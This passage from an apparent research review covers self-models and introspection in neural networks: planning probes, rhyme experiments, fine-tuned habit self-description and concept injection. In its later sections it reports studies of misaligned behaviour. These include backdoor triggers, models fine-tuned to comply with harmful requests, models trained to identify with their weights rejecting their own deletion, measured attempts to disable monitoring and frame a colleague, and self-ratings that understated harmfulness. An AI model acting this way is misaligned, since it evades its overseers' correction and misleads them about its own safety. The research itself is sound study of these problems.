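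A fixed body meets these conditions poorly. If a controller always has the same body, training can build that body's properties into the weights, as it does with gravity, and the controller never has to represent them as properties that could have been different. Learning several behaviours may then encourage shared features without encouraging a model of the body. This would explain why the evidence for a self is weakest in the study that tested for it most directly.

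These conditions come from comparing studies with different networks and tasks, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. One could start with Jhunjhunwala and colleagues' robot, training it on the same three behaviours while changing its leg lengths and masses between episodes, and train a second robot with a fixed body while changing gravity and friction instead. Both controllers would need a memory to work out what had changed. If the persistent group is a self, a probe should find leg length in the first robot's group much more easily than gravity in the second's. If the group is just a shared backbone, the probe should find both about equally easily.

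## Networks that represent what they are about to do

Wu and Xiao's agents kept track of the message they had just sent. A network can also represent what it will do next, which is the narrowest kind of model of its own behaviour. Any network's activations trivially contain information about its next action, so the cases worth studying involve actions or words several steps ahead.

### Planned moves in a puzzle game

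In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a small maze until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game from reward alone, over 250 million moves on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. The agent had no built-in simulation of the game and wasn't explicitly trained to predict its own moves.

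The agent's memory has the same layout as the board. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square, and the agent updates it three times, called ticks, before each move. The layout gave the agent a convenient place to store something about each square, so it was a hint, like the movable square in the attention experiment.

Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store two facts about each square: the direction from which it would next step onto the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for both. The correct labels depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the team let it play 3,000 levels, labelled the recorded activations afterwards and trained linear probes on them. A probe given only the 32 activations for one square did far better than a probe trained on the raw board. The agent's output wouldn't reveal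 this information, because it is only one move at a time.

The predicted directions form paths across the board that lead boxes to targets. Several paths grow at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the agent sometimes drops a blocked route or sends a box to a different target. When the team made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks to compute, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately. The board didn't change during those steps, so the improvement must have come from the agent's own computation.

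To find out whether the agent used these paths, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. The team added the probe's direction for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to a square at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route, compared with the share after adding random directions of similar size:

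| Layer changed | Agent's own route: probe directions | Agent's own route: random directions | Box's route: probe directions | Box's route: random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions worked surprisingly often, but their success varied greatly between sets, presumably because some of them disrupted the short route. The 200 levels of each type were also rotated and mirrored versions of only 25 designs. Even so, the probe directions did much better than random ones in every layer, which is good evidence that the agent uses the information the probes read when it acts.

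Bush and colleagues also tested a copy of the agent after every million moves during training, up to 50 million. The better the probes could read a copy's later moves, the more extra levels that copy solved when given five idle steps at the start.

It is less clear that the paths are about the agent. They may instead represent a solution to the puzzle, since a competent agent's future moves will mostly match a good solution. One could test this on levels with two equally short solutions, by checking whether the probe decodes the one this particular agent goes on to choose.

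The agent also differs from the drone controller and the ball-catching agent in that its input always shows the whole board. But its time is limited, and working out a route takes many ticks, so it benefits from keeping the route in memory instead of starting again at every move.

### Reading an answer before the model writes it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its basic training only asks it to predict the next token of a text. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, tested how much of a whole answer they could read from a model's activations before it had written anything. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base models behind them. They recorded each model's activations on a prompt, let it answer, and trained small probes to predict six things about the answer:

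- its length, or the number of steps in a maths solution;
- which animal would appear in a story, or which option the model would pick after explaining its reasoning;
- whether the answer to a difficult question would be right, or whether the model would judge a factual statement correctly.

In the chat models, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the real ones. The probes for the other four attributes beat random guessing. They still worked on a different dataset of the same kind, though less well for some attributes. Within each model family, the probes were more accurate on larger models. For the two attributes that the team tracked while the model was writing, the probes were accurate at the start, less accurate in the middle and accurate again towards the end.

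Dong and colleagues call this response planning, but much of what the probes predict may be predictable from the prompt alone. Any chatbot is likely to give a long answer to a question about why oceans matter, and is more likely to get a hard medical question wrong than an easy one. Beating random guesses doesn't rule this out, so a better comparison would be a probe trained only on the text of the prompt, or on a different model's activations as it processes the prompt.

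Even when the information comes from the model, it need not be a plan. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output far ahead, although the model only has to add two each time. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the activations they read influence the answer.

How far ahead the information reaches depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that in networks generating strings from an artificial grammar, the activations before each output mostly carried information about the next few tokens. In networks that had to find a path, the activations also carried a good deal of information about later tokens.

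### Why future words are readable

A transformer computes separate activations for each position in a text, and later positions can use earlier ones through attention. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two ways the activations at one position could come to carry information about a much later word. One is pre-caching, where the network computes something that doesn't help predict the next word, because it will help later, and this may make the current prediction worse. The other is breadcrumbs, where the network computes only what helps predict the next word, and this happens to help later as well.

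Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "fright" and a probe at the line break can predict that the network will end the second line with "night". Under the pre-caching explanation, the network has already computed the rhyme at the line break, even though the next word will only be "and", so that the rhyme is ready when the line ends. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, the network represents the poem as being about fear and darkness because this helps it choose a plausible next word, and the probe succeeds because "night" is a likely word in such a poem. The probe's accuracy could be the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires evidence from training.

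Let L_j be the loss on the prediction at position j, L the total, and θ_i the weights as the network uses them at position i. The effect of these weights on the total loss splits into two parts:

∂L/∂θ_i = ∂L_i/∂θ_i + Σ_{j>i} ∂L_j/∂θ_i

The sum on the right encourages pre-caching because it adjusts the computation at position i to improve later predictions. Wu and colleagues removed it with a stop-gradient, a procedure they call myopic training. A myopic network can still use its earlier activations, but training never shapes those activations for later use. If it predicts as well as an ordinary network, then breadcrumbs, the features computed for the current prediction, are enough for later predictions too.

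They first checked that transformers can learn to pre-cache at all. At each position n, a small network received a random number x_n and a switch z_n, which was 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. It had to output

y_n = z_n Σ_{i=1}^{10} sin(10x_{n−i}) + (1 − z_n)x_n

When p is small, the network usually only has to copy its current input, but occasionally it needs the sum of the sines of the previous ten inputs. Computing all ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer network, so it helps to compute each one in advance, even though the sine of the current input is never useful at the current position.

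The ordinary network did this. A linear probe could read sin(10x_n) from its first layer, although the sine has almost no linear relationship to x_n. At p = 0.3, the ordinary network's error was 0.003 and the myopic network's was 1.03; always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The ordinary network still learned to compute the sines at p = 0.01, even though each one has a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed.

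On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, from scratch. The ordinary version reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A version without access to earlier words reached 5.33, so the myopic network got about 94 per cent of the benefit of context without preparing for the future. Preparing for later words also made the ordinary network only slightly worse at predicting the next one. A new network that used the ordinary network's past activations but learned only to predict the next word reached a loss of 3.26, which is 0.02 lower.

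The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in a second set of models, which had 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. These models had ordinary training before the myopic training began, so the gap may partly reflect how well each recovered from losing pre-caching. The training texts were also only 64 tokens long, which left little room for long-range preparation.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) adds a third explanation, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful in one place can also appear where it is useless. In the couplet, the weights that compute the rhyme just before the last word, where the network needs it, may also compute it at the line break, and a probe would again find it there. In a network trained to predict legal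 moves in the board game Othello, Rofin and colleagues found that both pre-caching and circuit sharing helped the network represent squares that didn't matter for the next move.

They also found that myopic training hurt performance much more than Wu and colleagues had found. On simple children's stories, the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. Probes could read grammatical features about equally well in both networks, so pre-caching seems to help with something other than basic grammar. But the two teams may have blocked different things. Wu and colleagues still let later predictions adjust the weights that extract information from earlier activations. Rofin and colleagues appear to have blocked this too, which would also make it hard for a network to learn what to look for in the earlier text.

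In a larger model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues removed features one at a time and compared each removal's effect on the next token with its effect on later tokens. They then trained a simple map to predict tokens up to five positions further on. The map relied more on features that mainly affected the next token than on features that mainly affected later ones. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs and against planning.

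However, a feature can be useful now because it represents a later word. Hanna and Ameisen had models complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally continues with "an accountant". To choose between "a" and "an", the model needs some information about the noun. Training on the next word alone could therefore teach it to represent "accountant" one word early, and that representation would be both a breadcrumb and a plan. The Sokoban agent's route is likewise useful for choosing its present move. Knowing that training was myopic helps explain why a representation arose, but it isn't enough to determine whether the representation is a plan.

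### Do language models use their plans?

Hanna and Ameisen propose two conditions for a plan. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word, which they call forward planning, and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit, which they call backward planning.

The tests covered Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always chose "a". The larger models had features for words such as "accountant" that were active before the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely, and making them five times as strong corrected many of the cases that a model had got wrong. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because "a" is the default. This plan extends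 only two words ahead, but it meets both conditions.

Rhyme can be used to test for planning over a longer span. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues that prompted much of this work. The researchers examined features inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

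When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead, changing the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They could also make the model end the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. In a sample of 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method misses some features.

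Maar and colleagues looked for the same thing in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations on first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the model's activations at the end of a new first line. This changed the rhyme in every model. In one example, it turned "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

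Maar and colleagues then removed the first line and the last word, and had the model complete the rest. It chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had set up that rhyme. The researchers conclude that even models with a billion parameters plan in this sense.

Hanna and Ameisen got a less positive result with Qwen-3. The larger models normally rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, and changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made them produce the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time. But the new second lines were no better suited to the new rhyme than the old ones, since a model with its rhyme features still altered was equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either line. The models seemed to write most of the line with little preparation for the rhyme and to retrieve it from the first line near the end.

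Differences between the two tests could explain the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which may have hidden a small benefit from the new line. Maar and colleagues removed that push, so their test is more sensitive. But lines that end in words like "light" and "night" may share subjects as well as a sound, so the difference they added may have changed the subject of the poem. A line about golden skies would then suit "light" even if the model hadn't planned the rhyme.

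It is also unclear where the model stores the rhyme. Most of Maar and colleagues' changes worked best when made at the last word of the first line. The model has to represent that word anyway, and changing its sound changes what the next line must rhyme with, so their success there doesn't show that the model has already chosen a rhyming word.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the last word of a couplet's first line with the line break after it, in 14 open models from three families. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme word well. But when Ma and Rui replaced the activations there with activations from a couplet with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3 with 27 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme, up to 63 per cent of the time. The other models, including one with 70 billion parameters, hardly reacted, so they weren't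 using the rhyme information at the line break. Most of them did react when the activations were replaced at the last word of the first line instead.

Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3 to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions. Changing only what these heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break switched the rhyme 57 per cent of the time. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from five pairs of prompts. The heads may carry only the sound to be matched, so the line break could contain a reminder of the first line but no chosen word for the second. The "rabbit" and "green" results are better evidence of a chosen word, because "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with each other and "green" breaks the rhyme.

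All these models are small by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen, like Wu and colleagues, found that larger models prepare more for later words, so the negative results are weak evidence about the largest models.

### Is a plan a self-model?

A plan fits the definition of a self-model because it carries information about the system's own behaviour and helps control it. The Sokoban agent's routes are a good example, and the agent was not explicitly trained to represent them. But a plan covers only what the network is about to do in one situation, not how it usually behaves.

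For language models, it is harder to say that the information is about the model. During pretraining, the next word comes from a text that somebody else wrote, whatever the model would have chosen, so a representation of a later word is a forecast of that text. It becomes a forecast of the model's own behaviour only when the model writes and reads back its own output. Hanna and Ameisen found that the "accountant" features seemed to represent the word in general, not just as a planned word, so the features don't mark the word as the model's own.

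Training a model on its own output could change this. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that it would put more pressure on models to plan, because a model that chooses a bad "a" then has to continue the text from it. Maar and colleagues did find stronger signs of planning in models with post-training than in their base versions, but they didn't test which part of post-training was responsible.

Plans and forecasts are also accurate for different reasons. The Sokoban agent follows its route because the route is in its memory, so the route can match its behavior without the agent having any information about its habits. The same was true of the Hopfield network's memory. One of Dong and colleagues' attributes, whether the answer will be wrong, can't be a plan in this sense, because there is no reason for a model to plan a wrong answer. If a model's activations predict its mistakes better than the difficulty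 of the question does, the model has information about its own abilities.

A network can also represent a plan that it cannot report. The Sokoban agent has no way to describe its route, but a language model can be asked about its plans. Dong and colleagues asked theirs to estimate the length of an answer before giving it. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the real lengths, even after the models had seen examples. Most chat models did only slightly better, and all did much worse than the probes.

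The comparison favored the probes. They had trained on many answers of known length, whereas the chat models had to estimate length in tokens, a unit they rarely need to count. Asking for an estimate may also have changed the answer, and the team scored the estimates against answers the models had given without that request. A model might report its choice of animal or multiple-choice option more accurately, since it could name either without counting.

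## Language models that describe habits they were trained into but never told about

Dong and colleagues' chat models were poor at estimating the length of their next answer. Language models can do better when asked about a habit, even one they learned from examples that never mention it.

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) reported that language models can describe habits they were trained into but never told about. They used fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a small set of new examples. In one experiment, each example was a choice between a safe option and a risky one, such as a small reward for certain or an even chance of a large one. The correct answer was always the risky option, but nothing labelled it as risky. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that when the researchers asked a model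 for its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained on examples of insecure code could state "The code I write is insecure". In a third experiment, models learned to steer a conversation so that the user would say a particular word.

### From choices to a description

A model could answer "risk-seeking" by luck, since there are only a few plausible answers. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) set a harder test. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each choosing between things of one kind. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos. Every option had five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher score

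U = Σ w_i x_i

where w_i is the weight of attribute i and x_i is the option's value on it, rescaled so that different attributes are comparable.

Suppose Macbeth gives size a weight of 60 and ceiling height a weight of −40. One condo is 0.3 larger on the rescaled measure, and the other has ceilings 0.5 higher. The larger condo wins by 60 × 0.3 + 40 × 0.5 = 38 points. The training example contains both condos and the choice, but not the weights.

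The experiment had three steps:

1. The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices, 50 for each character.
2. The models made 5,000 new choices, from which the team calculated the weights they were actually using. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini.
3. In separate conversations, the team asked the models to imagine being Macbeth choosing between two condos and to report how heavily they weighed each attribute, without giving the choice itself.

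The reported weights correlated with the actual ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about what people want in a condo explains little of the result. The models also couldn't infer the weights from their own choices, because they never chose and reported in the same conversation. When the team trained them on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

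A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29 per cent of the variation in the weights. The preferences also belong to a character, Macbeth, so a model could learn that he dislikes high ceilings as it learns other facts about characters, and its report would be just as accurate. The experiment therefore shows that a model can describe what it has learned from examples, but it is weaker evidence that the model has information about itself.

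### Where the descriptions fail

A model can learn a habit well without being able to describe it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the random preferences accurately. In a separate run with the largest model, an early version's choices matched the intended preferences at 0.82, but its reports matched its choices at only 0.25. With more training on choices alone, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. After training, the 4 and 8 billion parameter models tended to report the opposite of their behaviour, and nobody has explained why.

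The form of the question seems to matter a great deal. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used open models to repeat Betley and colleagues' three experiments. After ordinary fine-tuning, 100 per cent of the answers about risk and 82 per cent of those about code described the trained habit. But the questions named the subject and often supplied the options, as in "Do you write secure or insecure code?"

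In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked more open questions, such as whether the model had unusual characteristics that it showed only for certain prompts. Their fine-tuned Qwen3 models described the trained habit less than 10 per cent of the time, and larger models did no better. The team then trained an add-on, the introspection adapter, on many models with known habits, so that attaching it to a new model would make that model describe its own habits. With the adapter, the rate for new habits rose to 37.7 per cent in the smallest model and 77.3 per cent in one with 14 billion parameters. The models evidently contained the information, but the adapter, like a probe, can extract information a model wouldn't otherwise use.

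Models have particular trouble describing hidden triggers, also called backdoors, which are features of a prompt that switch a habit on. Betley and colleagues found that models could sometimes tell that they had a trigger, but could not name it by default. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses the term "backdoor self-awareness" only for naming the trigger when the prompt doesn't contain it.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to take risks when a trigger was present and play it safe otherwise. It did this almost perfectly on new examples. But when they asked whether it had a trigger, it did worse than the original model.

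Shenoy and colleagues trained nine models to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter often made these models describe their failure to refuse, but not the cipher. The cipher's name had appeared only in users' messages, which the models never learned to produce. These results suggest that models have trouble describing a trigger because this kind of fine-tuning teaches them what to output, and a trigger is part of the input.

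Describing a habit is also different from predicting behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had to train models to predict their own answers to single prompts. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models' forecasts of how often they would behave in a given way were no better than their forecasts for AI agents in general.

### One constant direction

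Wang and colleagues propose a simple explanation for the successes. They fine-tuned their models with LoRA, a method that leaves a layer's original weights W alone and trains a small addition to them. Leaving out a scaling factor, the layer's output for an input x becomes

h = Wx + BAx

where A and B are two thin matrices. The change, BAx, could point in a different direction for every input. Wang and colleagues measured it at 40 positions, half of them in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the changes lay along the same line, so fine-tuning had done something close to

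h = Wx + cv

where v is a fixed direction and c is a number.

Suppose that the model's tendency to choose the risky option depends on u·h and its tendency to call itself risk-seeking depends on r·h, where u and r are directions that existed before fine-tuning. Adding cv to h changes the first quantity by c(u·v) and the second by c(r·v). Training on choices favours a v that makes u·v large, regardless of r·v, so the description changes only if v also has a component along r. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that it does, because the original model already has a general representation of risk that it uses for many purposes.

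They tested this by training v directly. v is a bias vector, also called a steering vector, which adds the same numbers to a layer's activations whatever the prompt. For the risky and safe choices, training only this vector produced self-descriptions as accurate as those from LoRA. They also looked up the words closest to the direction LoRA had found in a model trained to make safe choices. The list included "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", but also the seemingly unrelated word "clarinet".

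Bozoukov and colleagues extended the result to the other two habits. The table gives the share of answers that described the trained habit:

| What fine-tuning could change | Risky choices | Insecure code | Word game, "ring" | Word game, "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| One layer, along one direction | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| A constant vector only | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

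The vectors for risk and code were almost unrelated. Applying the risk vector before a question about code produced the trained description only about 20 per cent of the time, and applying the code vector before a question about risk did so about 10 per cent of the time. Each vector mainly affected its own subject, so fine-tuning doesn't seem to switch on a general ability to describe oneself.

In the trigger experiment, Wang and colleagues found that adding the same vector to every prompt could make the model take risks only when the trigger was present. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes what later layers attend to, so its effect depends on the rest of the prompt.

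### Common cause or self-model?

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats the bias-vector result as a sign that models become aware of their habits partly through introspection. A more mundane explanation is that the vector pushes the model towards risk in general, so the model both chooses the lottery and calls itself risk-seeking, without either causing the other.

Betley and colleagues acknowledged that the habit and the description might be "two different effects of the same training data". Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe the general problem in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*. When researchers change a model's internal state and the model reports the change accurately, their intervention may have caused the report by a route that bypasses the state. Such a report would fail the standard in Comsa and Shanahan's *Does It Make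 Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which requires a causal connection from the state to the content of the report.

The bypass could take two forms. Fine-tuning might store a separate statement, such as "I am risk-seeking", which would remain even if the habit disappeared, or one representation might drive both the habit and the description. A shared representation is closer to a self-model, because it carries information about how the model will choose and controls the choice. But that information may not be specifically about the model. A general push towards risk might also make the model describe its user, or a typical accountant, as a gambler. Asking the fine-tuned model the same questions about other people would help to settle this.

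Atkinson and colleagues provide evidence against the idea that a model stores a separate statement describing its habits. They trained 32 pairs of adapters, each pair on the same character. Both adapters in a pair made good choices, but only one gave accurate reports. The team then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to its choices and to its reports. The average similarity between these two patterns of contribution was 0.34 in the accurate adapters and 0.08 in the others. As a check, the team switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the adapter on the other. The accurate adapters needed only one-twelfth to one-eighth as many parts to recover the same share of their full effect.

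Where a model stores its preferences also seems to affect how accurately it reports them. In the inaccurate models, the parts that mattered for choices were most concentrated around layer 49, and those that mattered for reports around layer 38. In the accurate models, both were concentrated around layer 38. A model with 14 billion parameters, which couldn't report its preferences after ordinary fine-tuning, did much better when the team trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. They suggest that a preference has to be stored early enough for the layers that already put things into words to use it.

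We'd expect this overlap whether the report depended on the process of choosing or the two had a common cause. The similarity scores also vary too much to tell whether any one model's report is trustworthy.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They added directions to the activations of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which then played two gambling games or answered two questionnaires. Directions based on descriptions of risk-taking people clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but never clearly changed the gambling. Directions based on a model's own choices in a game changed the gambling in all 16 tests but had little effect on the questionnaires. Adding one kind of direction while subtracting the other usually made models describe themselves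 as more cautious while they gambled more, or the reverse.

These results don't rule out a shared direction for risk. The directions based on a model's choices in one game kept only 7 per cent of their effect in the other, so they may have encoded something like "turn over more cards". If the risky option in every training example also had the larger number, a direction for large numbers would fit the examples as well as one for risk, but it wouldn't change how the model describes itself. Wang and colleagues trained on varied scenarios, which makes such shortcuts less useful. A shared cause may still be fragile. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) also attributes reports and behaviour to a common cause, but finds that for most models the two no longer agree when they occur in separate conversations.

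Morris and Plunkett argue that a decisive experiment needs an intervention that changes a state and could plausibly produce an accurate report only through that state. For a trained habit, one could leave the vector in place and disable a later part of the network that the model needs for choosing but not for talking about risk, so that the model stops taking risks. If it still called itself risk-seeking, the description would come from the vector and not from the process of choosing. If the description changed too, the model might be using that process to describe itself, for example by working through an imaginary choice. It is difficult to find a part of the network that does only one of the two jobs.

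Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection in a strong sense requires a model to represent its own representations. A report that depends on one of the model's states would not meet this standard unless the model also represented that state as its own.

### When the habit is trained away

If fine-tuning stored a fixed statement about a habit, the statement should survive when the habit goes. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested something close to this. They relied on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, and then on correct answers or secure code. At each stage,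 they measured how harmful the model's answers were and asked it to rate itself, for example as harmless or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

| | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| After wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| After correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| After secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

The self-ratings fell even though the corrective examples didn't describe the model's character, which counts against the idea that the model was repeating a fixed statement about itself. If the answers and the ratings depend on a shared representation, the fall is easy to explain, because retraining could weaken that representation and so change both.

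After the correct trivia, though, the self-ratings fell much further than the models' harmfulness. The largest model's harmfulness dropped from 0.80 to 0.18. The averages imply that the two smaller models' harmfulness dropped only from about 0.67 to 0.55, yet their self-ratings also improved, so anyone who relied on those ratings would have thought the smaller models safer than they were.

Part of this gap may come from the way the team measured harmfulness, which was to generate ten answers to each prompt and count only the worst. If a model gives a harmful answer 8 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of ten answers is harmful is about 57 per cent. A low self-rating could therefore fairly describe the model's usual behaviour. Scoring the average answer as well as the worst would show how much of the gap remains.

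### From self-description to conduct

Conversely, training a model on descriptions of itself can change its choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, such as the model's weights or the process currently running, and excluded any statement that expressed a preference or an intention. Models trained to identify with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal to replace and delete those weights. But when an identical copy would take over, they approved their own shutdown 74 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original models.

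These were choices in written scenarios, and the training statements nearly implied them, since they included when the "I" would end. Still, the choices show that a trained self-description can affect decisions that don't appear in the training examples.

In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing a model's self-model could limit emergent misalignment. They used GPT-4.1 and two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Seed-OSS-36B. The harmful training examples included bad medical advice, risky financial advice and unpopular tastes in art. After this training, most of the models gave inconsistent answers to "Who are you?", and nearly all did little better than chance at recognising their own writing.

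The main intervention trained a model to recognise its own writing. In each of 2,000 examples, the model was given a news article and two summaries, one of its own and one by Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model. It had to pick its own. The team measured misalignment as the average of four scores, for false answers, harmful answers to open questions, attempts to disable monitoring and attempts to frame a colleague.

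Self-recognition training reversed misalignment, but so did training on correct financial advice, correct medical advice or general knowledge questions. In GPT-4.1 with the unpopular tastes, each of the four reduced the average misalignment score from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08. The original model scored 0.03. In Qwen2.5, self-recognition training was the least effective of the four. The reversal therefore gives no reason to think that the self-model is special.

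A better reason is that self-recognition was the only kind of extra training that lowered all four scores in GPT-4.1 when it came before the harmful training. It was also the most consistent across models, though not always the most effective. In Qwen2.5, training first on correct financial or medical advice worsened the damage from risky financial advice, while self-recognition training reduced it. In Seed-OSS, training first on correct medical advice protected best against the same risky advice.

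The team also mixed GPT-4.1's descriptions of itself into the harmful training data. This reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary harmless examples, but the largest amount used increased the training data by 50 per cent. It worked less well when the harmful data was insecure code, which had left the model's answers about its identity largely intact. When the team trained a fresh GPT-4.1 on self-descriptions written by a misaligned version, the fresh model became slightly more misaligned overall than the version that had written them.

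To test whether a damaged self-model causes misalignment, Tagade and colleagues trained models on the same pairs of summaries but with random labels. This increased misalignment in both open models, whether they did it before or after the harmful training. The versions of GPT-4.1 trained this way failed OpenAI's safety checks, so the team couldn't measure their misalignment.

It is unclear whether these effects depend on the model's self-model. A model can pick out its own summaries by learning how Claude 2.1 writes, and Tagade and colleagues don't claim that the task requires real self-knowledge. Random labels might also do harm because they reward arbitrary answers. A better control would ask the model which of two other models wrote each summary, with correct labels in one version and random labels in another. If the correct labels protected the model and the random labels harmed it as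 much as they did in the original task, the effects would not depend on its self-model.

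## Language models that notice changes to their own activations

Fine-tuning can teach a model a habit and a description of that habit at the same time, so an accurate self-description doesn't have to come from the process it describes. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights or input text. Neither the training data nor the prompt then contains information about whether a change has occurred.

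### Concept injection

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method, concept injection, in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. It has four steps:

1. Find the model's activation pattern for a concept, such as bread. Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply, and subtracted the average for many other words. The result is a pattern v.
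2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in half of the trials. Then ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. From just before the question until the end of the reply, add the pattern to the activations h at the same layer, so that h becomes h + αv. The number α is the strength of the injection.
4. Have another model judge the reply. It counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and claims the detection before mentioning the concept.

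The order matters because a model with the bread pattern in its activations tends to write about bread and could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. In one trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where the word made no sense, and only then changed its answer.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models at the time, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Without an injection, none of the released Claude models claimed a detection in 100 trials. Weak injections usually went unnoticed, and very strong ones produced garbled text or replies dominated by the concept. Random patterns worked much less well, with 9 detections in 100 trials even when they were as large as a concept pattern at four times the usual strength.

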